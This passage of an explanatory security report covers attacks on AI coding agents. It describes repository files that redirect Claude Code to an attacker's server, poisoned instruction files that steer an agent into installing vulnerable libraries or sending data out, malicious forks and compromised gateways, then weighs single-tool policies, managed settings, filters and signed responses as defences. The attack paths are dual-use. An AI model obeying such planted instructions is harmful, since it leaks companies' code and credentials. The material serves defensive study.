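None of these figures measures how many developers ran the malware. Microsoft told The Hacker News that it had notified "a small number of customers" who might have downloaded affected content, but didn't say how many had lost credentials. The attackers' upload accounts held hundreds of repositories of stolen data. SafeDep links one account, which held 236 of them, to the npm packages and others to the attack on GitHub projects, but doesn't say how many people the data came from.

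It is even harder to say how often an agent's configuration set off the malware. A developer who opened an infected project could have triggered it through VS Code's task or the test script without using an AI tool, and SafeDep's counts don't separate these cases.

Most of the thefts that investigators have traced began with something other than these files. An infected package probably stole Florescu's token. In May, TeamPCP also copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories, a theft that Sophos traces to a malicious editor extension. Infected packages could also reach far more people. One of those infected on 3 June had over 408,000 downloads a month, while Florescu's five projects had 1,459 stars in total. Neither number measures how many victims there were, but the gap suggests that infected packages did more of the damage. The contributor to `durabletask` is the only victim whose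 credentials these sources say may have been stolen through an agent's configuration, which is one of three possible explanations.

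## What does an organisation secure by authorising only one official tool?

A security team might reasonably adopt a single-tool policy, which approves one coding tool and forbids the rest. This has real advantages. For example, Miasma's files for Gemini CLI and Cursor would have done nothing at a company where everyone used Claude Code. But the policy only restricts which client people use, and most of the attacks described so far also work on the official client.

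### The case for one tool

With one supplier, a company negotiates the terms for its source code once, knows whom to call after an incident, and can use the controls that come with a business contract. Anthropic lists single sign-on, domain capture, role-based permissions and managed settings for its Enterprise plan. Single sign-on lets staff log in through the company's own account system, and domain capture brings accounts opened with company email addresses under the company's control. The negotiated terms and these controls don't cover a developer who signs up for other tools with a private email address.

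Each client needs its own security review, which takes time. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor keep their settings in different files and word their trust prompts differently. A company that allowed all seven clients in the GitSpawn research would have had eight flaws to track in September, with some vendors fixing them and others not. If it allows only one client, somebody can learn its settings well enough to notice an unusual one in a pull request. The company can also set one minimum version and check that everybody meets it.

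The best argument for authorising only one tool may be that it keeps the logs together. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes how the Compliance API, an interface for Enterprise customers, captures transcripts of Claude Code sessions on users' machines. Anthropic stores these transcripts for six years unless the customer has set a different limit. After a theft, an investigator could look in one place for what the agent did, instead of collecting logs in five formats from five suppliers.

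However, if the authorised tool has a flaw, every developer gets it on the same day, and the company has no other tool that it has already reviewed. Six years of transcripts will also contain a lot of source code, and probably some passwords, so the company needs to control who can read them.

### Six situations at an invented company

Suppose a software company called Dunmore has an Enterprise contract with Anthropic and this rule: "Developers may use Claude Code and no other AI coding tool." The rule covers only the client. Most of the developers connect directly to Anthropic, and one team uses a gateway that the security department has approved.

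| Situation | Is the policy breached? | Would anyone notice? | Who holds the code and keys afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fork runs under the command name `claude` | Yes, perhaps without the developer knowing | Not from the name; a check of the program's signature would show it | The usual backend, and the fork's author if the fork sends copies |
| A developer redirects the official client | No | The developer knows; the company might see a strange address in its network records | The new server's operator and any router behind it |
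| A repository redirects the official client | No | Probably not, unless the developer runs `/status` | The attacker gets the code the agent sends, and the developer's key unless the file supplies another |
| An attacker compromises the approved gateway | No | Not from the client; the gateway's own monitoring or a public warning might reveal it | The attacker, who can also take the provider keys stored there |
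| A repository contains a poisoned instruction file | No | Possibly in code review, or when somebody uses a stolen key | The usual backend, and the attacker if the agent obeys an order to send data |
| The official client contains undisclosed behaviour | No | Only if somebody analyses the program | The usual backend, and the vendor receives whatever the hidden code sends |

Only the fork breaks the rule as written, and even then Dunmore could easily count the developer as compliant. Typing `claude` runs the first program of that name the computer finds, which may be the fork, and an inventory that searches for the name will still find a match. If the fork uses the company's API key and sends its requests to Anthropic, the monthly bill will also look normal.

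Dunmore could extend the rule to cover backends. This would forbid developers from buying cheap access from a reseller, and most who knew the rule would presumably hesitate to do so. It wouldn't help a developer whose repository supplied the backend's address, because they didn't choose the backend and don't know it has changed. Dunmore's usage dashboard would show less activity on that developer's account, but a week of meetings could cause a similar drop.

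The gateway also poses a risk, although Dunmore approved it to gain more control. An attacker who compromised it could steal every session it can record. If all the developers used it, as a stricter policy might require, one compromise would expose the whole company instead of one team. The malicious LiteLLM versions of March 2026 searched for the kind of credentials such a machine holds.

Someone who steals code or keys normally copies them, so Dunmore would still have its repository and working keys, and nobody would find anything missing. Dunmore could replace a stolen key within minutes of learning about the theft, but it could not take back copied source code.

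Authorising only one official tool does not prevent attacks through poisoned instruction files. A developer can comply fully, using the approved client and backend under a valid contract, and the agent can still install a vulnerable library because an attacker recommended it in `AGENTS.md`. At most, a uniform set of tools makes it easier to know which instruction files to review.

If the official tool has undisclosed behaviour, the policy requires staff to run the program that contains it. The markers found in Claude Code in June 2026 did not expose Dunmore's code or keys. They are a concern because Anthropic delivered them through the same signed updates that Dunmore wants everyone to install.

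Disclosure would change this situation considerably. Anthropic's gateway documentation describes a block of text that Claude Code places at the start of the system prompt. The block contains the client's version and a fingerprint derived from the conversation. Anthropic's server removes an unaltered block before processing the prompt, while any other backend receives it. Like the markers, the block helps Anthropic attribute a request, but an administrator can read about it beforehand and turn it off for sessions that go through a gateway.

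### What a redirect does to the contract

Anthropic's promises depend on the account and the type of connection, so a redirect can take a Claude Code session outside Dunmore's agreement with Anthropic without changing the program. Dunmore's lawyers might wrongly assume that the agreement covers Claude Code wherever it runs.

Some business customers have a zero data retention arrangement, under which Anthropic doesn't store their prompts and responses except to comply with the law or combat misuse. The arrangement covers only eligible APIs, products that use the customer's commercial API key, and Claude Code on Enterprise plans. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and it warns that the arrangement may not apply to data that third parties store.

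A developer at Dunmore who sends a session through a reseller therefore gives the code to someone who has promised Dunmore nothing. If the reseller passes the request on to Claude, the request reaches Anthropic under the reseller's account and terms. Even if that account had zero data retention, the reseller could keep its own copy of the code.

For direct sessions, Dunmore also has to choose between getting central transcripts from Anthropic and asking it to keep nothing, because the Compliance API doesn't capture local sessions with zero data retention. Anthropic says that a group it calls Covered Models, which includes Claude Fable 5, requires 30 days of retention. It offers these models with zero data retention only to organisations it has expressly authorised. A developer could therefore change how long Anthropic keeps the company's code by switching models in the same official client,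 if the company's arrangement permits both models.

A company may use Claude through a cloud provider's European region because a customer's contract requires its data to stay in Europe. That choice applies only to the cloud provider's service. If a developer switches to a reseller's address, the code goes to the reseller's server and then to the next router, wherever those are. The location of an approved gateway matters too, because the gateway reads the request before the cloud provider receives it. If the gateway is in Virginia, the data leaves Europe even when the model runs in a European region.

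The rules for American health data are the most specific. A company that handles patient records under HIPAA needs a business associate agreement with a supplier that processes them. Anthropic's agreement covers Claude Code only with zero data retention until the customer applies Anthropic's HIPAA configuration. After that, it covers sessions on the user's own machine, but the cloud features are unavailable and the customer can't remove the configuration.

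Anthropic excludes gateway sessions from that configuration, whether or not the gateway is suspicious. A hospital that set up a gateway to supervise its developers could therefore lose the configuration it needed for patient data. An agreement may still cover some gateway sessions, because Anthropic also has the older route with zero data retention and offers a HIPAA-ready API. The hospital would need Anthropic to confirm its exact set-up in writing before any patient data went through it.

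The agreement also covers only the organisation that accepted it. A contractor who works on the hospital's code with the same official client, but under another company's account, can't rely on the hospital's agreement. An auditor who finds Claude Code on both the contractor's laptop and a hospital employee's therefore learns very little about who is responsible for the data.

### Alibaba bans Claude Code

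In an internal notice on 2 July 2026, Alibaba told its staff that they could no longer use Claude Code, Anthropic's official client, in the office from 10 July. *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) quotes the notice, which cites "back-door risks" and adds the tool to a list of high-risk software. The report comes from the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Business Today reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Alibaba recommended its own coding agent, Qoder, as an alternative.

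Alibaba gave the hidden markers as its reason for banning Claude Code, but it was already in a dispute with Anthropic. *Alibaba bans Claude Code over hidden Chinese user tracking* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had accused Alibaba of running the largest known distillation attack on its models. Alibaba also had a commercial reason to prefer Qoder, its own product. Independent researchers had confirmed the markers, so the security concern had a factual basis. But the ban is weak evidence of how dangerous Claude Code was, because a company with a rival product and a grievance might have banned it over a smaller problem.

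The timing suggests that Alibaba was concerned about more than one piece of code. Anthropic had said that its 1 July release would finish removing the markers, and Alibaba issued its notice the next day. If Alibaba had objected only to the markers, requiring the new version would have been enough. But a company that has just found one undisclosed feature can't be sure there are no others, even after an update from the same vendor.

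Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, and it is unclear how Alibaba's employees had been reaching it. Any employee who used a reseller was letting an outsider read the company's code. That would have been a far greater exposure than an altered apostrophe, although Alibaba's quoted explanation concerns only the client.

A vendor's signature protects a company like Dunmore from a fake copy of a tool, but it doesn't show what the vendor put in the genuine one. The copy of Claude Code with the markers was genuine and validly signed. A security review has a similar limit, because it covers only the version reviewed. The markers arrived in an ordinary update, so even a careful review of the previous version would have been out of date.

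Alibaba employs the people who write Qoder, so it can ask them what the program does. Most companies don't have that option with the tool they authorise. If Dunmore switched to Qoder, it would still have to rely on an outside vendor's account of what the program does.

### Cursor keeps working while its owner and suppliers change

A vendor's supplier can also withdraw, even if the client stays the same. Cursor offers models from several companies, including OpenAI. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end the contract that supplied its models to Cursor. It proposed 12 November as the shutoff date and said it wouldn't provide future models in the meantime.

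OpenAI said its contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. It said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Twitter, after Elon Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. This average may hide a larger effect on teams that had standardised on one of those models. Developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by entering their own OpenAI keys or going through Microsoft Azure or Amazon Bedrock. At a company that had approved Cursor, the tool would have looked the same, but who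 supplied the model, and under which contract, would have changed. Any agreement the company had with OpenAI might not have covered developers who used personal keys.

OpenAI never carried out the shutoff. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. Constantin (2026), *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, reports that it keeps OpenAI's models in the tool and adds the whole GPT-6 family, including the Astra models that OpenAI had intended to withhold. OpenAI said the deal included stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, but neither company has explained them. The financial terms are also undisclosed, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its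 models*.

Cursor was renamed Grok Build on 30 November, with its editor, agent sessions and choice of outside models unchanged, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 SpaceX 达成协议，前者 AI 模型将接入 Grok Build* (2026). An older terminal program already called Grok Build, the one in the GitSpawn research, became its companion. A policy that approved "Cursor" in July therefore used an outdated name by December. A policy that approved "Grok Build" in October meant the terminal program, but by December its wording also covered an editor that the company might never have reviewed.

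Cursor had changed suppliers less visibly before. It built its coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. The article relays a CNBC report on an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, which others can download and run on their own servers, so using Composer 2 didn't by itself send anyone's code to Moonshot. But a company that had approved Cursor, an American tool, and banned Chinese models could have broken its ban by selecting Composer 2, whose name doesn't show that it is built on one.

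None of these changes required a developer to do anything wrong. Approval therefore has to cover more than a product name. A company would need to record the owner, model suppliers and contract it reviewed, and review the tool again when any of them changes. Even a policy of authorising one tool therefore requires several security reviews rather than one.

### Does a strict ban push use out of sight?

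A ban works only if developers follow it, and there is little good evidence on how many do. In *Top 6 Claude Security Risks to Watch*, Borah (2026) writes that most organisations have no visibility into how their staff use Claude. Borah describes a developer giving Claude proprietary code without asking the IT department, but provides no data on how common this is. Borah works for Akto, which sells security software for AI agents and gains customers if companies believe the claim. The article's statistics are about other matters. For example, Borah cites an audit by the security company Snyk that found at least one flaw in more than a third of nearly 4,000 agent skills.

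The decoy relays and the audit of resellers used in academic papers, both described earlier, give more direct evidence that people do serious work through backends nobody has vetted. But neither team knew whether an employer or university had forbidden this, and neither measured what share of all developers did it. A company therefore can't use these studies to estimate how many of its own staff ignore its rules.

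Borah nevertheless recommends focusing on "governance and visibility rather than blocking", and the argument doesn't depend entirely on Akto's interests. Suppose Dunmore has banned OpenCode, and a developer who strongly prefers it copies the project to a personal laptop and uses a private account. Dunmore then loses the records it would have had by allowing OpenCode with a company key. If a password later leaks from that laptop, Dunmore needs to know, but the developer has a good reason not to report it.

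The market for Claude in China provides some support for this. Demand there continued despite Anthropic's regional restrictions, and many customers went to resellers. The comparison is limited because these customers had no official way to buy Claude, while Dunmore's developers already have a capable approved tool. They have less reason to go elsewhere, unless the approved tool is poor at their kind of work or they keep reaching its usage limits.

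A ban on unapproved tools can reduce total risk even if some developers evade it. If it stops nine developers from using an unvetted reseller and drives a tenth developer to use one on a private laptop, the company may well be better off. Whether it is depends on how many people stop, how many hide their use, and how much riskier the hidden use is.

Companies would have trouble measuring whether a ban stops developers from using a tool. If Dunmore bans OpenCode and OpenCode traffic disappears from the office network, the developers may have stopped using it or moved to using it at home. The network records would look the same in both cases.

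## Which controls protect an organisation against forks, redirects and hostile repository files?

Technical controls can catch forks and redirects that a written ban misses, but each has gaps. For example, a signature check detects a fork but not a redirected session, because the redirected client is genuine.

### Checking that the program is genuine

A company can check the coding tool on each laptop for Anthropic's cryptographic signature instead of searching for a program named `claude`. The check exposes a trojanised copy or a modified build, because nobody else can sign as Anthropic.

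A software allowlist prevents unlisted programs from starting. An administrator can list a program by its location, its signer or an exact fingerprint of the file. Location is the weakest option because someone can put another file in the same place. A fingerprint matches only one version of the file, so somebody has to add a new one for every release. Listing the signer is a practical compromise for a tool that updates as often as Claude Code, although it would also have allowed the versions with the hidden markers.

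Allowlists are awkward for programmers, who regularly build new, unsigned programs. A company would probably have to permit interpreters such as Node and Python, so a client written as a script, such as a Python port of the leaked code, would run inside an approved program. A signature check can therefore confirm that a laptop's copy of Claude Code is genuine, but it is poor evidence that the laptop is running no other client.

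### Settings that developers and repositories can't override

Managed settings control the genuine client. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* lists four ways to deliver them: from Anthropic's admin console or a gateway, through device-management software, as a file in a system folder, or in a part of the Windows registry that the user can edit. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes a similar policy file for Codex. The table also draws on *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, a list of the available locks from the security vendor PromptArmor.

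| What an administrator may want to lock | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Can require an Anthropic login | Not among the constraints OpenAI lists |
| Backend address | Can fix the base URL | Not among the constraints OpenAI lists |
| Hooks | Can block hooks from users and repositories | Can enforce the company's own hooks |
| MCP servers | Can limit them to the company's list | Can limit them to the company's list |
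| Permissions | Can turn off the mode that skips nearly all approvals, and ignore permission rules from users and repositories | Can restrict the approval policy and the sandbox mode |

Neither policy affects Cursor, which has its own settings.

Claude Code's hook lock would have helped against Miasma, because it blocks both hooks in an infected repository and hooks the worm has added to a developer's personal settings. It doesn't block the VS Code task or the poisoned test script. The lock also turns off harmless hooks, such as a team's automatic formatting, so Atlan, a data company that distributes a Claude Code plugin, leaves the lock out of its recommended policy.

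Codex checks MCP servers against an approved list by both name and identity, such as the path of the program a server starts, so a user can't get around the list by renaming a server. But someone could still replace the program at the approved path, as an OpenAI developer conceded in the message introducing this check (mirrored at git.halfakop.ru). Checking the file's fingerprint would catch that, but the rule would then stop matching whenever the program was updated.

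OpenAI also separates requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which users can change during a session and Codex restores at the next launch. A company that sets its sandbox only as a managed default therefore can't enforce it. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Enterprise Managed Configuration*, notes that an administrator's command rules can make Codex prompt for approval or block a command, but can't approve one in advance. Codex enforces the company's hooks but doesn't deliver the scripts they run, so the company has to install those separately.

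### When a redirect switches off the policy

The admin console is the easiest way to deliver managed settings to Claude Code, since nobody has to configure each laptop. But Anthropic states that the client doesn't fetch these settings when the base URL points somewhere other than Anthropic's API. A developer who changes it to a reseller's address in the terminal therefore also loses the console's hook and MCP rules. According to Anthropic, `/status` then reports that the client skipped the settings, but the developer who set the address is the person most likely to see that.

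A policy file or device-management profile on the laptop avoids this problem, because the client reads it locally. A company that uses both routes needs to check how they combine. By default, Claude Code takes most settings from the highest-ranked source that contains a policy and ignores the others without a warning. If the IT department sets one harmless preference in the console, the hook lock that the security team set in a local file can stop working. Since version 2.1.242, an administrator can set the client to merge the sources instead.

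Setting the base URL in managed settings is the most direct control against a redirect. Anthropic's *Roll out an LLM gateway for your organization* explains that the managed value overrides lower-ranking settings and any value the developer sets in the terminal. Not Diamond's *Internal Gateway* supports this, warning customers that a managed base URL conflicts with the router the company sells, which redirects Claude Code by changing the same address.

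Anthropic gives these instructions to companies that use a gateway. A company that connects directly could presumably lock the address to Anthropic's own. Claude Code also has separate variables for the addresses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft services, so the administrator should check those too.

Requiring an Anthropic login gives only partial protection. The client then rejects API keys and gateway tokens at startup, which would stop a settings file that contains a reseller's key. It would not stop a file that only changes the address the client connects to, and the client could send the token from the company's login to that address. Anthropic also warns administrators not to combine the login requirement with an ordinary gateway credential, because developers would be unable to start work.

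A fork or any independent client can ignore all of these settings. The official client may also miss them in some environments. Sessions in Anthropic's cloud don't read a file on the developer's laptop, and Claude Code inside WSL, which runs Linux programs on Windows, reads the Windows policy only if the administrator has turned that on. A minimum version stops an old client from starting, but it doesn't end a session that has been open for weeks.

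### Limiting what a command can reach

A sandbox limits what a bad command can do if it runs. An administrator can restrict Claude Code's sandbox to network domains on the managed list. A script that has collected passwords then can't send them to an unlisted server, whether a router forged the command or an instruction file led the model to request it.

Builds also need the network, so every domain missing from the list interrupts someone's work. The sandbox wouldn't normally stop a redirect either, because the client sends its own requests to the backend from outside the sandbox. Hooks and MCP servers are programs that the client starts, so an administrator should test whether the sandbox covers them.

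### Filtering outbound traffic

An outbound filter lets machines contact only approved addresses, whether a developer, a repository or a fork chose the address. It also works when a tool connects through a router on the laptop itself. The tool's configured address is then `localhost`, which doesn't show where the traffic ends up, but the filter checks the router's onward connection.

A software company's network filter has to allow sites such as GitHub, and Miasma uploaded stolen credentials to GitHub repositories. If the filter allows Anthropic's API, the address alone doesn't show whether a developer is using the company's account or a private one. The filter also has no effect on a laptop at home unless the laptop's traffic passes through the company's network.

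Strict filtering can break features of the official client. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's fast mode checks its availability by calling Anthropic directly, even when the session uses a gateway. If the filter blocks that call, fast mode can report a connection error while the rest of the session works. The safety check for web pages also calls Anthropic directly.

An organisation needs the network filter even if its laptops run monitoring software. Anthropic warns that Windows security sensors can't detect processes inside WSL 2, so the company's records may omit a client running there. The filter can still block that client's connections.

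### A company gateway as a control

A gateway simplifies the filter. The company can approve its own gateway instead of several model providers and block the rest, apart from the few direct calls that Claude Code needs.

Anthropic also offers a gateway that companies run themselves, and says it handles sign-in, model requests, managed settings and telemetry. Because developers sign in to it, the gateway can deliver different policies to different groups, which the admin console can't yet do. It also delivers policy to sessions that go through it, while the console's settings don't reach sessions behind other gateways.

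The drawback is that every developer depends on one service, the gateway. If it fails while the base URL is locked and the filter blocks every other route, no developer can use the agent. Attackers also target gateways, as they did with the malicious LiteLLM releases. On 1 October, Crosley added eleven security advisories for LiteLLM to his account, including one for the provider-key flaw described earlier. A company that runs a gateway has to patch it as urgently as the system that stores its passwords.

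Web application firewalls don't work well in front of a gateway, because they inspect incoming requests for signs of an attack and prompts full of source code can look like one. Anthropic therefore tells administrators to exempt the gateway's path from that inspection. Without this exemption, a short test message would pass but real sessions would fail, so a company might find the problem only after the rollout.

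For companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, the Compliance API can provide records without a gateway. Trend Micro's *Governing Claude Enterprise in Environments Where Inline Controls Can't Go* describes a product that uses these records to detect a leaked password or a suspicious prompt, but can't block either in real time. Trend Micro also sells a product that can block them, and recommends it for companies that are able to use it.

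### Keys that are less useful to a thief

Anthropic recommends that only the gateway hold the provider's key, and that each developer get a separate gateway key that doesn't work with the provider. If the gateway accepts connections only from inside the company's network, a thief outside it can't use a stolen developer key.

Short-lived keys and tokens limit the damage further. Claude Code can run a helper program that fetches the current key from the company's secrets store, so nobody has to keep a permanent copy in a settings file. TrueFoundry, a gateway vendor, describes a program that fetches a fresh token for each user and writes it into the managed settings. Miasma's operators could not have used Florescu's months-old GitHub token if it had expired after a day.

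But developers can't work if the program that issues the keys fails. Scoped model keys also don't protect the other credentials on a laptop, such as those for GitHub or Amazon's cloud. Those credentials need short lifetimes and narrow permissions too.

### Reviewing the files that steer an agent

Most code-hosting services can require approval from a particular person before anyone merges a change to certain files. On GitHub, a file named `CODEOWNERS` lists who is responsible for which files. A company can assign `.claude/`, `.mcp.json`, `AGENTS.md` and similar files to someone who understands them. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra recommend that companies also define which of these files a repository may contain.

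Required review works only if nobody can bypass the pull request, as Miasma's operators did with stolen tokens. It also doesn't protect a developer who downloads a stranger's repository. Its main drawback is the time it takes reviewers.

A scanner can check every change before a person does. Simple rules are enough for some settings. A search for `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` in a repository's files will find a plain redirect, which a legitimate project rarely needs. Instruction files are harder to check, because an instruction to steal keys can be written in ordinary English. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra argue that scanners therefore have to interpret the meaning of a file's instructions as well as check its syntax. Google's AI scanner flagged the malicious `tasks.json` and the secretive skill described earlier.

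Google sells this scanner, and the article reports selected successes but no false-alarm rate. The article also describes a skill for stealing Windows credentials that was labelled for authorised use only. The scanner correctly rated its contents high-risk, but a security team may have a legitimate reason to keep such a file, so someone still has to know why it is there.

Codacy's *We Scanned 34,266 Repos* gives some idea of what a company might find in its own instruction files. Codacy, which sells code-checking software, ran an open-source tool called AgentLinter on repositories belonging to 1,353 organisations that had the feature enabled. The tool found problems in 1,604 repositories, or 4.7 percent. Those repositories belonged to 354 organisations, or 26 percent, which Codacy rounds to one in four in its headline.

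Most of these problems had little to do with attacks. More than 13,000 concerned unclear wording, and nearly 5,000 concerned instructions that didn't say what the agent should do when something failed. About 1,150 concerned security, roughly 6 percent of the total. Codacy breaks down 978 of them:

| Security finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Dangerous command permissions | 449 |
| Possible exposure of personal data | 437 |
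| Possible routes for sending data out | 71 |
| Passwords or keys written in the file | 21 |

Codacy produced these figures with a tool it wants companies to use, and it doesn't report checking the findings by hand. It also doesn't say how many of the 34,266 repositories contained an instruction file, so the 4.7 percent could greatly understate the rate among those that did. The scan suggests that careless instructions are common, but it doesn't count malicious ones.

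Opening an unfamiliar repository in a disposable environment is safer than any inspection. The developer uses a virtual machine or container with no personal files or long-lived keys, and deletes it afterwards. A malicious hook can still run, but there is little for it to steal. The agent needs a credential to reach its model, and this should be short-lived and have a low spending limit. The method takes a few minutes for each project, and it fails if the developer copies in their usual keys to make the tests work.

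### One malicious pull request at Dunmore

Suppose an outside contributor sends Dunmore a pull request that fixes a real bug but also adds a `.claude/settings.json` file containing a new base URL and an API key. If Dunmore merges it, developers who already trust the project will receive the file the next time they update. The table tracks the file from the pull request to a developer's laptop, on the assumption that each control works as intended.

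| Control | What it does here | If Dunmore doesn't have it |
|---|---|---|
| Scan of settings files | Flags the new address before anyone merges the file | The file depends on a person noticing it |
| Required reviewer | Rejects the file and asks for the bug fix alone | A colleague may check only the bug fix and merge both |
| Signature check | Nothing, because the client is genuine | No difference |
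| Managed base URL | Overrides the file's address | Claude Code tries to contact the attacker's server |
| Sandbox | Probably nothing, because the client itself makes the connection | Probably no difference |
| Outbound filter | Blocks the connection | The attacker receives the session |
| Short-lived, scoped keys | Limit what the attacker can do with any model key they obtain | A stolen key may work for months |

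The scan should catch the file, and the reviewer should stop it if the scan misses it. If both fail, the managed base URL keeps the session on its approved route. The developer might notice nothing, so the file could stay in the repository until a contractor without Dunmore's policy opens the project. If the outbound filter blocks the connection instead, the session fails and the blocked address appears in a log. This interrupts work but gives Dunmore a reason to look for the file.

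If all four are missing, scoped keys do little to reduce the main loss, which is the source code and any passwords the agent reads.

A client could read the settings file in a pull request before the required reviewer sees it. A careful colleague may download the branch to test the bug fix, or an automated server may run a coding agent on every pull request. Dunmore should therefore review changes to settings files in the browser first, and run outside contributions in a disposable environment behind the filter.

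A version of this attack that used `AGENTS.md` would get further, because a managed base URL and an outbound filter don't stop a sentence that recommends a vulnerable library from an approved package registry. To catch it, Dunmore would depend on the reviewer, a scanner that understood the sentence, or a separate check for vulnerable packages.

### What a signed response would prove

None of these controls does the job of the provider signatures described earlier, which would let the client check that a tool call arrived unchanged. In sign-c, the scheme from Luo and colleagues, the provider signs a short record for each response:

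b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

Here *s* identifies the session, *t* is the conversation turn, *q* is the request and *c* is the part of the response that the client will execute. κ puts the content into a standard form, and H turns that form into a short fingerprint. If a router changes one package name in a command, the fingerprint no longer matches and the client refuses the call. The session and turn numbers prevent a router from reusing an old response.

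A valid signature would prove that the provider's system produced those tool calls in answer to that request, but not that the calls were safe. If a poisoned `AGENTS.md` led the model to install a vulnerable library, the provider would sign that call too.

The client also has to know in advance which key to check the signature against. Luo and colleagues suggest fetching the key directly from the provider or including it in a signed installer. The signature check doesn't protect customers who get both the client and its key from a reseller, because the reseller could have supplied a false key.

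Legitimate gateways make the scheme harder to use. Sign-c tolerates simple reformatting but may not tolerate translation between providers' formats. Anthropic makes the gateway responsible for handling the differences when Claude Code uses Anthropic's format and the model runs on Amazon's or Google's cloud. Luo and colleagues tested only reordered fields and changed spacing on one router. They did not test translation between providers or streams that a router had taken apart and reassembled.

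A gateway may also change a tool call on purpose, such as to replace a public package address with the company's internal one. The signature check would then fail, because the client can't distinguish a helpful change from an attack. The gateway could block the response instead of editing it. A valid signature would still show that the response was unaltered, but blocking would cause more interruptions. Or the gateway could sign its edited version with the company's key. Clients would then have to trust the gateway again, and an attacker who took it over could sign anything.

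Routers that choose a model for each request raise a similar problem. Not Diamond, for example, sends each turn to the cheapest model it considers good enough. The client would need to accept keys from every provider on the company's list, and it would reject a response from any other provider.

No source shows a provider signing tool calls by late 2026. *Your AI Gateway Is a Skeleton Key* (2026), published in March by the vendor Airia, reports that OpenAI didn't sign its API responses. Anthropic signed the model's extended thinking blocks, but not the text or the tool calls. Liu and colleagues found no provider enforcing a signature check in April, and Luo and colleagues reported the same gap in May. In November, Anthropic still listed only three uses for the response headers that Claude Code reads: detecting stalled connections, deciding when to retry, and showing usage limits.

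One provider could start signing responses without waiting for the others. Luo and colleagues propose putting the signature in a separate response header, which older clients would ignore and newer ones could require. They disclosed the problem and a proposed fix to Anthropic, other affected vendors and the maintainers of new-api.
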